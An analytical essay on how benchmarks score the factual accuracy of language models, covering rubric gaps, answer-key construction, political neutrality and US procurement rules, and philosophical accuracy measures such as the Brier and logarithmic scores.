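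### Mistakes that no criterion mentions

Even well-chosen weights only work on errors that the evaluator notices. Farrow, Li and colleagues tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) using HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. For each question in HealthBench, clinicians wrote a rubric listing what a good reply should or shouldn't contain. The researchers took replies by OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert one medical error into each without changing the rest, and scored both versions with the same rubric.

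Most often the two versions got the same score. The researchers calculated how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, so a rubric that always gave both versions the same score would get 0.5 and one that always scored the original higher would get 1. HealthBench got 0.599. The HealthBench version for professional use, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, did barely better than chance.

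Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair, and in 80% of reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed unanimously that wrong doses and numerical thresholds could do so, yet these were among the errors the rubrics detected least often. In one example, a reply with a dose a hundred times too high got the same score as the safe original.

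Farrow and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the rubrics. A criterion such as "tells the patient to seek urgent care" catches a reply that tells the patient to wait, but nobody can list every wrong number a model might invent. An error that no criterion mentions has a weight of zero, however dangerous it is. General criteria such as "the advice is accurate" don't help much, because the grading model still has to spot the mistake on its own.

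NOHARM may partly share this weakness. Its precision covers only recommendations that match one of the 4,249 actions on its list, so a harmful suggestion that none of the eight original models made would not lower the score. It also gives half credit for the right drug at a different dose. A dangerous overdose could therefore earn points unless the list includes it as a separate mistake.

Checking each claim against search results would cover errors that nobody anticipated. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that had tied under the rubric, and it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original replies, and nobody knows without a further check how many of those claims were real mistakes. Both claim-by-claim checking and harm ratings seem necessary, because the checking doesn't measure how much an error matters and the ratings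 don't find unexpected errors.

### Is a harm-weighted score still a measure of accuracy?

One might object that a score weighted by harm has stopped measuring accuracy and measures safety instead. This is clearly true of the Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score, which Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes for medical advice to patients. The score adds up the weights of risky phrases in a reply, such as instructions to stop a drug or go to an emergency room, and adjusts for length:

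risk score = total weight of the risky phrases ÷ (1 + log(1 + number of tokens))

Doshi set the weights by hand, based on earlier research and clinical safety concerns. For example, discouraging a patient from seeking care counts for more than urging them to seek it. Doshi describes the weights as a rough order of severity, not as estimates of harm.

As Doshi acknowledges, the risk score doesn't assess whether a reply is correct and is meant for comparing models. If someone with chest tightness and shortness of breath asks whether to wait at home, "go to the emergency room" is good advice, but it raises the score, while a reply about the weather would score zero. Longer replies also score lower. With natural logarithms, stretching a reply from 20 tokens to 200 lowers its score by about 36%, even if the risky advice stays the same. The tests used 200 invented questions and four small models,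 so they show that the score can distinguish between models, but not that it predicts harm.

The objection is much weaker against weighted precision, because importance affects how much each claim counts but not which claims are true. If every claim in a reply is true, its weighted precision is 100% whatever the weights are, and if every claim is false, it is 0%. Correcting a false claim raises the score as long as that claim has some weight.

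In NOHARM, physicians' judgments about benefit and harm determine both how much an action counts and whether recommending it was right. This is hard to avoid, because advice such as "start this antibiotic" can't be looked up the way a date can. NOHARM is best understood as a measure of how good the advice is, including its accuracy, completeness and likely effects.

Defenders of weighting can reply that an equal-weighted score also ranks errors. It treats ten mild errors as worse than one severe error, and few people would endorse that ranking if they saw it written down. This is a good reply to anyone who uses an equal-weighted score to decide which model is safer or better. It is less convincing against someone who only wants a count, because saying that a model made ten errors doesn't imply that they were worse than another model's single error.

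Some people need a plain count of errors. An editor who must check and correct every false statement in a model's draft may spend about as long on a wrong middle name as on a wrong profession, so for that editor ten errors are about ten times as bad as one. A patient deciding whether to follow a model's advice has no such reason to count errors equally.

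## Who decides which answer counts as correct?

Whoever writes the answer key decides which answers count as correct. In the formula for a score, truthᵢ is the answer given in the key. If that answer is wrong, every model that gets the question right can lose points.

### Sources, experts and majorities

Evaluators mostly get reference answers by copying them from a source they trust, asking an expert, or asking several people and keeping the answer they agree on. Many tests combine these methods. For example, SimpleQA's annotators had to agree with each other and back up their answers with web pages.

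Copying reference answers from a source takes little work, and anyone can check the result. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* bases its reference answers on the British government's website, which is sensible because the government sets the rules for its services. But official pages can be wrong. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reports that Stirling Council's website wrongly gave £8.86 as the weekly payment for asylum seekers in catered accommodation. A test that used that page as its answer key would have scored a model that gave the outdated figure above one that gave the current figure.

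Asking several people helps only if most of them tend to be right. Suppose three people judge a claim independently, and each has a probability p of judging it correctly. The majority is then right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three annotators answer independently and each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. *TruthfulQA* is full of questions that many people get wrong, so a public vote could easily have put the misconceptions into the answer key. Real annotators also aren't fully independent, since two people who read the same web page can make the same mistake.

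### Experts who label and experts who audit

Experts are the obvious people to judge difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts could check long research reports written by AI systems that search the web. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. The specialists proposed research questions in areas where they had published, and chose the reports they felt most confident about checking. They knew that some of the claims were hidden tests, and that they had to pass these tests to receive full pay.

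The researchers already knew the correct verdicts for 143 hidden claims. They had made 120 of these claims by inserting an error into a real sentence from a report. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

The researchers then had an AI agent check the same claims and submit evidence wherever it disagreed with the current verdict. The specialist's new job was to decide which verdict had the stronger case, and that verdict went into the answer key. The researchers repeated this twice with more capable agents.

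| Round | What the specialists did | Hidden claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labelled the claims alone | 60.8% |
| 1 | Audited a first agent, using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Audited the researchers' own agent, using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | Audited the researchers' own agent, using GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the first audit, the specialists usually resolved disagreements with the agents correctly rather than simply deferring to them. When the agent was right and the specialist wrong, the specialist changed the verdict on 32 of 40 claims. When the agent was wrong and the specialist right, the specialist kept the verdict on 19 of 23. Both were wrong about another 16 claims, and all 16 stayed wrong because auditing can fix a mistake only if somebody disputes it.

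The specialists' score of 60.8% probably understates their accuracy on ordinary claims. Most of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so someone who rejected all of them would have scored about 84%. The specialists must have missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, which is a serious weakness in people writing an answer key. But according to the final verdicts, only 27% of the claims without planted errors were unsupported, so there were fewer errors to miss in those claims.

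A poor key also makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose every verdict is either "supported" or "unsupported", a model is right with probability a, the key is right with probability k, and their mistakes are independent. Then

expected score = (1 − k) + a(2k − 1)

With an answer key that is 60.8% accurate, a perfect model scores 60.8% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 58.6%. With a key that is 90.9% accurate, the same models score 90.9% and 82.7%. The true gap between the models is ten points, but the measured gap is 2.2 points with the first key and 8.2 points with the second.

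When models can challenge the answer key, a persuasive model can change the answers used to score it. Huang and colleagues' own agent was the challenger in the last two rounds and later got the highest score on the finished benchmark. Using GPT-4.1, it agreed with the key on 83.4% of claims, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. Some of that lead could come from having helped to write the key. The researchers acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the habits of its challengers and auditors. They plan to have experts audit the benchmark again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

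The agent also did well on tests it hadn't helped write. Its answers matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, and the researchers raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7% after examining the disagreements. That check could only raise the estimate, though, because they didn't look for claims where the agent and the old label were both wrong.

### What the single-answer rule leaves out

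Designers can avoid many of these problems by asking only questions that have one undisputed answer, as SimpleQA does. But the score then gives no weight to propositions that are disputed or too complicated for a short answer. A model gets the same score whether it explains a live controversy fairly or presents one side as settled fact.

Excluding disputed questions is easy to defend for a test of recall. If the answer key takes one side on a disputed question, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects the model's mistakes or the key writer's opinions. But the score is misleading when people read it as a measure of how truthful a model is in general, because the test leaves out disputed subjects.

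A designer can bring some of those subjects back by asking about the dispute itself. Economists may disagree about whether a rise in the minimum wage cost jobs, but anyone can check what a particular official review concluded. The designer still has to choose which reviews to ask about, and a model that can repeat every review's conclusion may still be bad at judging how much weight each one deserves.

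Huang and colleagues' benchmark labels claims "inconclusive" when the evidence doesn't settle them, but the main results merge this label with "contradictory" into a single category of unsupported claims. Merging the two is reasonable if the aim is to stop models from overstating the evidence, though it means that a claim nobody has settled counts the same as one that the literature refutes.

### Four nations and one answer

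Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity that reported the council's mistake, has built a benchmark that includes contested subjects. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. They then marked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

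The evaluators used five criteria to judge the chatbot's answers. Factuality means that the claims are accurate and represent the evidence properly. Transparency covers sources and uncertainty, timeliness means that the information is current, and consistency means that the chatbot gives materially the same answer each time. "Civic responsibility" means that information on democratically important questions is balanced, avoids amplifying misinformation and helps people take part in public life.

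Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

An answer can be right for most people and still be false as a general statement. England charges for prescriptions unless the patient is exempt, as many are, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have abolished the charge. "The UK charges for prescriptions unless you are exempt" is therefore false, although it gives the right rule for most people in the UK, since most live in England. An evaluator who asks the question once and marks this answer wrong is judging the statement as worded. One who asks about each nation separately has to decide how much each of the four answers counts toward the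 score, as does a designer who tests a model in several languages.

Civic responsibility is the criterion most open to political objection, because people disagree about what balance requires. Full Fact could reply that it lists the criterion separately, so a reader who rejects it can still use the marks for factuality. Full Fact also published its questions and reference answers with the report, and in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* it promises a benchmark that outsiders can audit. That is more than most designers offer. However, the first set has only 22 questions, so if they all counted equally, one disputed reference answer would move a model's score by about 4.5 percentage points.

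In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts in 15 countries also gave separate scores for factuality, neutrality, balance and tone. Separate scores are useful because an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out everything that one side would want a reader to know.

### Can training on facts produce a political lean?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that accuracy and neutrality can be hard to separate in training. They studied reward models, which developers use to score text and steer a language model towards high-scoring answers. They trained these models in three sizes on each of four sets of true and false statements, including a set of science questions, a set of obvious everyday facts and *TruthfulQA*.

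The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The lean was usually stronger in larger models. Left-leaning statements scored higher on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

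The researchers tested two explanations. One was that the training data contained political material, but they found very little and removed it. The other was that true statements and left-leaning statements shared a stylistic feature, such as how often they used "not". A simple model that used only short runs of words showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, which a language model had written, but not on the other three datasets. Style may therefore explain part of the result, but the cause of the rest remained unknown.

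Many of the statements were about what governments should do, and a reward model trained on science questions has no obvious way to score those, so the results don't show that left-leaning statements are truer. The reward models may also have learned associations between facts and politics from text used in earlier training, so the results don't show that the training facts were biased either. The models were small, and an older language model wrote the political statements, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Fulay and colleagues add that what counts as political changes over time and that their own definitions were centred on the United States.

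The study raises a difficulty for anyone who wants a model to be both accurate and even-handed. Suppose two parties each make ten factual claims, and eight of the first party's claims are true but only five of the second's. A perfectly accurate model would accept only the true claims, so a test that counted acceptances would show a lean towards the first party. A model that accepted the same number from each party would have to make at least three mistakes.

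People could argue that some of the verdicts in that test are wrong, a factual dispute that better evidence might settle. Or they could accept every verdict but object to the choice of claims, because twenty others might have favoured the second party. More evidence about the original twenty claims can't resolve that objection.

### "Truth-seeking" as a condition of sale

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, tells US agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such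 as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The case for the order is reasonable. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. A picture that gets the Founding Fathers wrong is inaccurate whatever anyone thinks of diversity programmes, and a government has good reason not to buy a tool that makes such errors on purpose. The order also applies only to government purchases, and vendors can meet its neutrality principle partly by disclosing their instructions to the model, rather than by proving that it has no slant.

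However, the text is less neutral than the title of its second principle. Its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether people have biases they aren't aware of is at least partly an empirical question, so treating the concept as ideology takes a side before looking at the evidence. Trump also used loaded language at the signing, where he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

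The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. The memo repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for benchmark scores on accuracy and honesty, and for the results of bias tests, such as those that use matched pairs of prompts on political topics.

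The memo names no benchmark, answer key or pass mark. This keeps the government from writing an official list of truths, which many people would find alarming, but it lets vendors choose which tests to report. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the memo's aims but objects mainly to leaving that choice to vendors. Hickok wants independent evaluation because companies can pick tests that make their models look good or train their models to do well on popular ones. Hickok also points out that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

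Hickok's main example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told the budget office that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust denial, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. This is a strong objection to how the government has applied its own rule, because the dispute is over what is true and the historical evidence for the Holocaust is overwhelming. But Hickok goes too far in saying that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is factual. The agent in *DeepFact* searched for evidence and agreed with an expert-audited answer key on more than four in five claims.

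Vendors raised different objections when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed a contract clause based on the principles. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies found terms such as "unbiased AI principles" vague. A trade coalition added that contractors who merely pass on someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality.

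The GSA conceded much of this. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. But the government can still run its own automated tests for truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a formal rulemaking will follow.

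The two principles remain in force elsewhere. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory procurement policy based on the budget office's memo. The Pentagon followed on 20 October with model contract language, which its components can adapt to the risk of each purchase. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the official who sent out the language reminded buyers that compliance was mandatory. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

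### Testing for another government's narratives

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House published an AI action plan. In it, the White House asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, to test Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

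There are good reasons to run such a test. China's government censors discussion of subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and requires public AI services in China to follow its content rules. An agency that uses a model to summarise foreign news needs to know whether those rules affect the answers. Many of the narratives also concern events with plenty of independent evidence, so calling a claim about those events inaccurate needn't be a political judgment.

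"Misleading" is harder to apply, because a statement can be true and still mislead by what it leaves out, so someone has to decide what a fair account would have included. A buyer also learns little from a ratio of four to one without the underlying rates, since 4% and 1% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. And a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square repeats no narrative, so counting only repeated narratives would miss one of the most common effects of censorship.

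A critic could accept all of the center's verdicts and still object to the choice of narratives. The questions cover false claims by China's government, so a model that repeated false claims by the American or Russian government would lose no points. The test therefore covers only one source of error and can't show that DeepSeek's models were less accurate overall. The budget office's memo has a similar gap, because it suggests that agencies ask vendors about changes they made to comply with any government's regulations except those of the US federal government.

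Testing every model on false narratives from several governments, including the US government, would largely answer this objection. The designers would still have to decide how many questions each government gets. They would also need people whom both sides trust to write the answer key, and finding those people may be harder than finding the questions.

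## Does accuracy-first epistemology supply a neutral measure?

Each choice discussed so far, from which questions to ask to how heavily to penalize an error, depends partly on what someone wants from the answers. Some philosophers have tried to explain what makes beliefs accurate, and why accuracy is worth having, without reference to how the beliefs will be used. If they have succeeded, an evaluator could perhaps use their measure and avoid disputes about weights.

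### Accuracy instead of money

Probabilism is the view that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. For example, credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1. Philosophers call credences that obey these laws coherent.

The traditional argument for probabilism is about betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.2 that it won't. They would think it fair to charge 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If they sell both, they collect 80 cents and pay out $1 whatever the weather, so they lose 20 cents.

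The philosopher James Joyce thought this was the wrong kind of reason, because losing money has no bearing on whether a belief is true. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), he appealed to accuracy instead. He treated a credence as an estimate of a truth-value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A wrong estimate is better the closer it is to the actual value. If a baseball player gets five hits, an estimate of three was better than an estimate of two. A rational person should therefore aim for credences that are, in their best judgment, at least as close to the truth as any others they could have.

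In 1998 Joyce treated accuracy as one virtue of beliefs, alongside simplicity, informativeness and good justification. Richard Pettigrew takes the stronger, accuracy-first position in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016). He argues that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value, and tries to derive the rules of rational credence from it, including the rule for responding to new evidence.

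### A worse score whatever the weather

The argument needs a way to measure accuracy. The usual example is the Brier score, which *ConfidenceBench* averages over its questions. Here it is simpler to add up the terms:

Brier score = Σ (vᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the credence in proposition i, and vᵢ is the proposition's truth-value. A lower score is better. Joyce's example uses the credences of the person who lost 20 cents.

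| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

If it rains, the first pair scores 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, and the second scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The second pair is also closer to the truth if it stays dry, so in decision theory it is said to dominate the first. Anyone with the first pair can work out, without knowing the weather, that they could have been more accurate. No other pair dominates 0.7 and 0.3, since any change that improves the score in one kind of weather worsens it in the other.

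The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the general theorem, which covers any measure that is continuous and strictly proper. Each incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and nothing dominates a coherent set. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already proved this for the Brier score and its relatives, but he was describing a game with cash penalties. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, later gave conditions under which de Finetti's argument also works for other strictly proper scores. Joyce treated the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy, so that someone with no interest in money still has a reason to avoid it.

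### Why the score has to be proper

Strict propriety, which Horowitz's argument also assumed, means that coherent people expect their own credences to do best. On the Brier score, someone with a credence of p in a proposition expects a credence of x to score

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on x, and the first is zero only when x equals p, so the expected score is lowest there.

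The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It is −ln c for a true proposition and −ln(1 − c) for a false one, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The absolute-value score, a more obvious measure, fails the test. It adds up the distances between credences and truth-values. *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives the example of a ball drawn at random from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. The sensible credence is 1/3 for each colour, and it scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever ball comes out. A credence of 0 for each colour is absurd, since one of them must come out, but it scores only 1 in every case, so on this measure it dominates the sensible credences.

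That is a good reason to reject the absolute-value score, but it works only if we already know which credences are sensible. Levinstein doubts that propriety follows just from the idea that accuracy is closeness to the truth, because absolute distance is an ordinary way to measure closeness.

Joyce returned to the problem in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). Joyce argues that any coherent set of credences could be the right one to hold given some evidence, such as knowledge of the objective chances, so a good measure shouldn't rule any of them out in advance. Alan Hájek objected that some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves, may not have chances at all. This is a fair objection to the claim that every coherent set of credences could match the chances, but it doesn't help the absolute-value score, which gives the wrong result even for balls drawn from an urn.

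A later argument, by Robbie Williams and Pettigrew, starts from a remark by Frank Ramsey. If someone must give the same credence to every proposition in a set, the most accurate credence should be the share of them that are true. With two truths out of three, the Brier score is best at 2/3, as required, but the absolute-value score is best at 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports that, among continuous measures that add up the scores for individual propositions, exactly the strictly proper ones pass this test. This argument seems better than the one about chances because it appeals only to credences and the number of true propositions.

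### Neutral between aims, or between propositions?

A measure could be neutral between practical aims, so that it doesn't favour a doctor's purposes over a gambler's. It could also be neutral between propositions, so that it doesn't favour accuracy about drug doses over accuracy about films. Accuracy-first theory can settle the argument about benchmarks only if its measure is neutral between propositions.

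Joyce's argument has a good claim to neutrality between practical aims. The proof mentions credences and truth-values, and nobody's purposes come into it. On propositions, however, it is neutral only in the sense that it takes no position. Suppose we multiply each term of the Brier score by a fixed positive weight:

weighted Brier score = Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − cᵢ)²

A person with credences pᵢ who considers credences xᵢ then expects a score of

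Σ wᵢ[(xᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Whatever the weights, this is lowest when every xᵢ equals pᵢ. The weighted score is therefore strictly proper, and the theorem about incoherent credences holds for it just as it does for the ordinary Brier score. Joyce's original conditions already allowed such weights. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, even prefers the weighted version to the ordinary one as a measure of epistemic value, because knowing about fundamental physics is worth more than knowing about an old sitcom. (Weights that change with the facts are another matter, as they can make the score improper.)

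The theorem therefore holds for every fixed weighting and doesn't determine which one to use. In an invented example, Ana and Ben have credences in two true propositions, one about a film and one about a drug dose.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the truth about the film | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Credence in the truth about the dose | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Brier score with equal weights | 0.26 | 0.37 |
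| Brier score if the dose counts three times | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Ana is more accurate with equal weights, but Ben is more accurate when the dose has more than about one and a half times the weight of the film. Both can be coherent, so nothing dominates either of them, and Joyce's theorem has no bearing on which did better.

One might reply that equal weights are the neutral choice. Joyce discusses a principle, Extensionality, that would require them, since it lets a score depend only on credences and truth-values. Its defenders say that the importance of a truth affects how much we should care about being accurate, not how accurate we are. This seems right for a single proposition, since a credence of 0.9 in a true proposition is off by 0.1 whether the proposition is about a film or a drug dose.

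But a total has to combine the distances, and if they are weighted equally, the result depends on which propositions are on the list. Joyce's discussion of Copernicus and Kepler shows how much the list can matter. Suppose Copernicus was as confident that the Earth's orbit is a circle as Kepler was that it is an ellipse. Strictly speaking, both were wrong, because other bodies pull the Earth slightly off an elliptical path. Joyce agrees that Kepler was more accurate, and explains this by the many other truths that Kepler's belief supported, such as that the Earth's average distance from the Sun varies with the seasons. This explanation is plausible, but it puts Kepler ahead only if the list includes those other truths.

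The test that Williams and Pettigrew took from Ramsey excludes unequal weights, but only because it uses a share of truths that counts each proposition once. Suppose one of two propositions is true and has a weight of 1, while the other is false and has a weight of 3. With these weights, the best single credence for both is 1/4, but the test requires 1/2 because one of the two propositions is true. Someone who thinks accuracy about doses matters more than accuracy about films would want to use a weighted share instead, and has no reason to accept the test in its original form.

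In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce sets out the case for and against Extensionality and leaves readers to decide.

### Two proper scores, two winners

Agreeing on equal weights still wouldn't produce a single ranking. Suppose Carla and Dev have credences in two unrelated propositions, both true.

| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the first truth | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| Credence in the second truth | 0.05 | 0.3 |
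| Brier score | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.01 | 2.41 |

Carla does better on the Brier score, but Dev does better on the logarithmic score. Both scores are strictly proper and weight the two propositions equally. Including Carla's and Dev's credences in the negations wouldn't change either result if those credences are coherent, because it would double every score.

The scores differ in how heavily they penalize Carla's mistake. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a credence of 0.05 in a truth is 0.90, and complete certainty that it is false would raise the penalty only to 1, the maximum for a single proposition. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. It is 3.00 for a credence of 0.05 in a truth, 4.61 for a credence of 0.01, and infinite for a credence of 0, which no amount of accuracy on other propositions can offset.

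The ranking of real forecasters can also depend on the scoring rule. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had given probabilities for the same 21 world events. The rankings by Brier score and by logarithmic score had a correlation of only 0.15. The forecaster who came third on the Brier score came last on the logarithmic score because some of their extreme forecasts turned out wrong. Another forecaster was sixth on the Brier score but second on the logarithmic score.

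With only ten people and 21 events, one bad forecast can move someone several places. Merkle and Steyvers say the correlations might be higher with more forecasters, and that earlier researchers often found similar rankings on the popular scores. The example is evidence that the choice of score can matter a good deal in practice, but it is a poor guide to how much it usually matters.

### Every proper score as a mix of decisions

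A theorem in the statistician Mark Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) explains where the disagreement comes from by connecting a person's score with the decisions they would make.

Suppose someone deciding whether to take an umbrella loses t by carrying it on a dry day and 1 − t by getting caught in the rain without it, where t is between 0 and 1. If their credence in rain is p, their expected loss is (1 − p)t if they take the umbrella and p(1 − t) if they leave it at home. Taking it is better when p is greater than t, so t is the threshold for acting. A low threshold suits cases where doing nothing could be disastrous, such as when there may be a bomb in a building. On a factual test, a model's confidence threshold is t when the penalty for a wrong answer is t ÷ (1 − t), the ratio of the two losses.

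Schervish showed that a proper score for a single proposition is, in effect, an average of such losses over all the thresholds. If the proposition is true, a person with credence c fails to act at every threshold above c and loses 1 − t each time. If it is false, they act at every threshold below c and lose t each time. In symbols,

score if true = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = c to t = 1

score if false = ∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = c

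The sign ∫ means adding up over the range of thresholds, and w(t) is the weight on decisions with threshold t. With w(t) = 1, the formulas give (1 − c)² ÷ 2 and c² ÷ 2, which is half the Brier score and so produces the same ranking. With w(t) = 1 ÷ (t(1 − t)), they give the logarithmic score. The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds evenly, while the logarithmic score gives decisions with a threshold of 1% or 99% about 25 times the weight of those at 50%.

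Suppose Carla and Dev have to decide at every threshold whether to act on each of their two propositions. Both propositions are true, so failing to act is always a mistake.

| Threshold for acting | Carla's mistakes | Dev's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% to 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% to 99% | 1 | 2 |
| Above 99% | 2 | 2 |

Dev does better between 5% and 30%, and Carla does better between 30% and 99%. With even weights, Carla gains 0.49 in the higher range and loses 0.41 in the lower one. With logarithmic weights, she gains 1.19 and loses 1.79. A security guard deciding whether to evacuate buildings should probably prefer Dev's credences, and someone who acts only when a proposition is more likely true than false should prefer Carla's.

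Levinstein uses the theorem to defend the pragmatist view that credences are valuable because they guide decisions. On this view, the right score for a person depends on the decisions that person expects to face, and it will often differ from one proposition to another. This explains propriety, which had seemed to lack an explanation, because any sensible way of averaging over decisions produces a proper score. But the view offers no measure that is independent of practical aims.

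Joyce doesn't have to accept that view. The theorem shows that two descriptions of a score are mathematically equivalent, but it doesn't explain why anyone uses the score. A philosopher could choose the Brier score for purely epistemic reasons, without considering decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella. That philosopher would still give Carla and Dev the same ranking as someone who expects to face every threshold equally often. Hardly anyone faces them equally often, so the even weighting needs a defence as much as any other.

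### Arguments for the Brier score

If only a single score were correct, it would settle the disagreement between Carla's and Dev's supporters. Many in the programme think the Brier score is correct, and Levinstein counts Pettigrew's book among the works that favour it.

*Accuracy and Coherence* collects several arguments for the Brier score. One comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who showed that the average Brier score is the sum of two quantities, one measuring how badly calibrated the credences are and the other how poorly they separate truths from falsehoods. For example, if two of four propositions are true, someone who gives each a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the truths from the falsehoods at all, and has an average score of 0.25. Someone with credences of 1 in both truths, and 0.1 and 0 in the falsehoods, is slightly miscalibrated but has a much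 better score of 0.0025. Combining both virtues so simply counts in the Brier score's favor, but it doesn't show that any other combination would be a mistake.

The economist Reinhard Selten offered a more direct argument. Suppose that one theory puts the chance of an event at 0.5, another puts it at 0.9, and one of them is right. Selten thought that the wrong theory should count as equally far from the truth in either case. The Brier score meets this condition, because someone relying on the wrong theory can expect to score 0.16 worse than someone relying on the right one, whichever that is. On the logarithmic score, the gap is 0.37 if the true chance is 0.9 and 0.51 if it is 0.5.

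This requirement is attractive, but a defender of the logarithmic score can reject it. Someone who thinks near-certainty is especially dangerous will want to penalize a theory that assigns a probability of 0.9 more heavily than one that assigns 0.5.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a few conditions, including one much like Selten's, lead to a score made up of squared differences. His result does not fix the weights on those differences, and Joyce gets equal weights only by adding Extensionality. Joyce also accepts that some kinds of epistemic evaluation may call for unequal weights, for example to reflect how informative the propositions are.

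Another argument for the Brier score, from Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew, assumes that inaccuracy depends on the straight-line distance between a person's credences and the truth. The supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that they give no reason to prefer this distance to the sum of absolute differences, which would lead back to the absolute-value score. Overall, the case for the Brier score's shape is respectable, but the case for equal weights still assumes something close to equal weights.

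### Conclusions that need no choice

Another reply is that we don't have to choose a score. In 1998 Joyce suggested treating accuracy as a vague concept that we can make precise in many ways, and relying only on what every reasonable way has in common. Every continuous, strictly proper score counts against incoherent credences, so we can accept probabilism without choosing a score.

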